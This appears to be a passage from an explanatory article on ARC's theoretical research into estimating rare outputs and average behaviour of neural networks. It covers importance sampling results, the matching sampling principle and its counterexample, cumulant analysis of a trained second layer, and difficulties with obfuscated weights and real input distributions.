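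Both versions of importance sampling had a lower average loss than Quadratic Logit Decomposition and Gaussian Logit Difference. Gaussian Logit Difference barely improved on guessing the same constant for every token. The random-walk version of importance sampling did better on larger models, and the token-by-token version did better on smaller ones.

The scoring helped the winners, however. For a true probability p and an estimate q, the loss was

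p/q − ln(p/q) − 1,

which is infinite when q = 0, and importance sampling often returned zero. Wu and Hilton therefore passed every method's estimates through a fitted curve before scoring them. Fitting that curve requires true probabilities, which a user would not have.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, repeated the test with a loss that stays finite when the estimate is zero and needs no such adjustment. Importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest tokens. Quadratic Logit Decomposition overestimated, and its estimates were furthest off for the rarest tokens. A new method, which moves a population of activation vectors towards the target in stages and multiplies the probabilities of the stages, had less bias. It beat Quadratic Logit Decomposition at all three model sizes when the score penalized over- and underestimates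 equally, but did worse than it when the score penalized underestimates much more heavily.

The new method must assume a distribution for the activations, so it also provides evidence about their shape. Replacing a heavy-tailed distribution with a Gaussian raised the loss during tuning by a median factor of five. All these extrapolation methods start from sampled activations, though, so they test the Gaussian assumption but not how moments propagate through trained weights.

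Wu and Hilton remain interested in alternatives to importance sampling because it must find an input that produces the rare output. If a model computed a cryptographic hash, finding an input for a given hash value would be practically impossible, but treating the hash as random would immediately give a good estimate of that value's probability.

### The matching sampling principle

ARC's hope of handling trained networks rests on a conjecture, the matching sampling principle, which it set out in November 2025 in *Competing with sampling*. Write M(c, x) for the output of a network with parameters θ. Here x is the random input to average over, and c is a second random input, the context. The principle asserts that every architecture has an estimator G, and every choice of θ has an explanation π no longer than a constant times the length of θ, such that for every tolerance ε:

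1. G takes at most a constant times as long as 1/ε² runs of the network.
2. Averaged over contexts, the squared error of G's estimate of the mean over x is at most ε² times the variance over x.
3. G is mechanistic.

The first two conditions describe what sampling achieves with N = 1/ε² runs. The context rules out a trivial solution in which the explanation is just the answer.

The third condition has no formal definition. Roughly, a mechanistic estimator derives its answer from the network's structure, without assuming that untested inputs behave like tested ones. Suppose a crude argument gives an average output of 0, but the network outputs 1 on all 100 inputs tested, out of 2ⁿ possible inputs. Sampling would estimate the average as 1. Without an explanation for those outputs, a mechanistic estimator would give 100/2ⁿ, because it would correct the crude estimate only for the 100 tested inputs.

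The case for the principle is that any discrepancy too large to be chance must have a cause, which an explanation can include. Suppose a simple argument predicts that a circuit with 100 input bits has an average output of 0.5, but the true average is 0.49. Detecting this difference by sampling takes about 10,000 runs. If the cause is that only the first ten bits affect the output, an explanation can include that fact, and checking the 1,024 combinations of those bits gives the exact average.

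Because an explanation is useful only if someone can find it, ARC has a second version of the principle, in which an explaining algorithm follows the training run and builds π as training builds θ. The algorithm's running time may be at most a constant multiple of the training time.

### The stronger conjecture and its counterexample

For about six months, ARC also pursued the stronger conjecture that some mechanistic estimator always outperforms sampling rather than only matching it. ARC measured performance by cumulative squared error, the sum of an estimator's squared error over all budgets. For sampling, this sum is proportional to 1 + ½ + ⅓ + …, which grows without limit. The conjecture required the mechanistic estimator's sum to be finite, which corresponds to an improvement by a logarithmic factor.

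On 4 December 2026, Hilton and colleagues reported finding such estimators in several settings. One estimates the fraction of assignments that satisfy a random logical formula, and another estimates the result of multiplying and summing random arrays of numbers. A third gives the covariance of the output of a chain of linear operators, even in the worst case.

The same note contains the counterexample mentioned in the previous section, which ARC has checked in the proof assistant Lean. In outline, each input follows a long chain of random lookup tables, which it shares with more and more other inputs as the chain goes on. The consequences differ for three statements:

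- The counterexample disproves the paper's Conjecture 4.2, a version of the stronger claim that measures cost by the number of queries to a random function.
- It makes Conjecture 2.1, the main conjecture about actual computation, very likely false. A full disproof may need an extra assumption that some problem is computationally hard.
- It leaves the matching sampling principle standing.

No one has proved the principle, and a complete proof would require a definition of "mechanistic". ARC had hoped to use strict improvement over sampling as a formal substitute for that word, but the counterexample rules out the strongest form of this idea. Neither the successes nor the counterexample involves trained networks.

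### A trained second layer

The November 2025 post reports partial progress on one trained case. The network has n₀ Gaussian inputs, a very wide hidden layer with random weights, and a trained second layer that feeds a single output unit with its own activation function. The exact formulas for one hidden layer give the mean and variance of this unit's preactivation f, but the unit's mean output depends on the whole distribution of f.

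ARC does not expect cumulant propagation to work here, because the largest cumulants need not be those of low order. Squaring units provide a simple example. (The calculation follows from the moment formulas for quadratic forms and is not in the post.) With squaring units, f = xᵀSx, its variance is 2 tr(S²) and its fourth cumulant is 48 tr(S⁴). The excess kurtosis, which is the fourth cumulant divided by the squared variance, is therefore

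12 tr(S⁴) / tr(S²)².

If S is a multiple of the identity matrix, this equals 12/n₀, which approaches 0 as the number of inputs grows. If S = wwᵀ, so that f = (w·x)², it equals 12 for any number of inputs. With at least n₀(n₀ + 1)/2 hidden units, the second-layer weights alone can produce either matrix, so training can too.

ARC expands f in Hermite polynomials of all the inputs. The coefficients of degree d form an array with d indices, and each cumulant of f is an infinite sum of products of these arrays, similar to the traces above. The explanation π is large enough to hold the arrays whenever 1/ε² is smaller than the width of the hidden layer, and ARC believes that an algorithm could learn them alongside the second-layer weights. Summing the series by brute force is fast enough if the hidden layer is vastly wider than the input, but ARC was still looking for an efficient method for less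 extreme widths.

When training sets all the weights, even tiny networks can be too hard to analyze mechanistically. In *AlgZoo*, Hilton (2026) describes a 432-parameter network with 16 hidden ReLU units that reads ten numbers one at a time and reports the position of the second largest. A mechanistic estimate of its accuracy that performed as well as sampling would, in Hilton's words, be "a major research breakthrough". The largest AlgZoo model that ARC more or less fully understands has 32 parameters.

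### Separating structure from randomness

As a remedy, Wu and colleagues propose splitting trained weights into a structured part, which training selected to reduce the loss, and a random remainder. They borrow the idea from the mathematician Terence Tao, who describes many problems in number theory as a contest between structure and randomness. Cumulant propagation could handle the random remainder, but the structured part would need separate treatment.

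In the network with two units that always fire together, both units depend only on x. An estimator that used this fact could treat positive and negative x separately. For negative x both units output 0, and for positive x their difference is −x, so the network's output is 0 in both cases and the error disappears.

For larger networks, ARC imagines giving the estimator "advice" about which high-order deviations to track, and updating that advice slightly after every training step. The advice might describe a more structured distribution from which the trained weights look like a typical random draw. ARC does not think this works exactly as stated because, for example, a network might first scramble its own weights with a function that is hard to invert, and the structure that matters would then be in the scrambled values.

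An estimator may need access to the training run as well as the finished weights. Most cryptographers believe that any program can be rewritten so that its code reveals nothing beyond what it computes. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) explains that an estimator given only the finished weights could therefore fail on a network disguised in this way. According to the post, ARC does not yet fully understand a single non-trivial problem of this type, and continued failure on simple examples is a potential "huge red flag".

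In *Returning to ARC*, ARC's executive director estimates a 10% or so chance that the organisation will achieve its most ambitious goals before AI systems make its researchers' work obsolete. The director thinks good explanations of trained networks very likely exist, but gives less than even odds that finding them is not much harder than training the network.

### Inputs without a formula

The proven guarantees assume both random weights and inputs drawn from a distribution with an explicit formula, such as a standard Gaussian. The distribution of users' questions to a chatbot has no such formula, and a developer has only examples of the questions.

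One way around this is to fit a distribution to the examples and propagate it through the network. Suppose the network is max(x, 0) and its inputs are single numbers from a Gaussian with variance 1 and unknown mean. If the true mean is 0, averaging the network's outputs over T examples gives a mean squared error of 0.341/T. The one-unit formula has slope ½ at zero, so estimating the input mean from the same examples and inserting it into the formula gives an error of about 0.25/T, which is 27% lower.

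Learning the input distribution from examples is not mechanistic, but *A Mike's-Eye View* defends it on the grounds that nothing has optimised the data to mislead an observer, whereas training might have optimised a network to do so. The advantage also depends on choosing the right family of distributions. If the inputs are not Gaussian, the estimate can have a bias that more examples do not remove. Replacing handwritten digits with Gaussians already lowered accuracy by 2.4 points, and text is much further from Gaussian than images of digits. As of June 2026, ARC had spent very little time on this problem.
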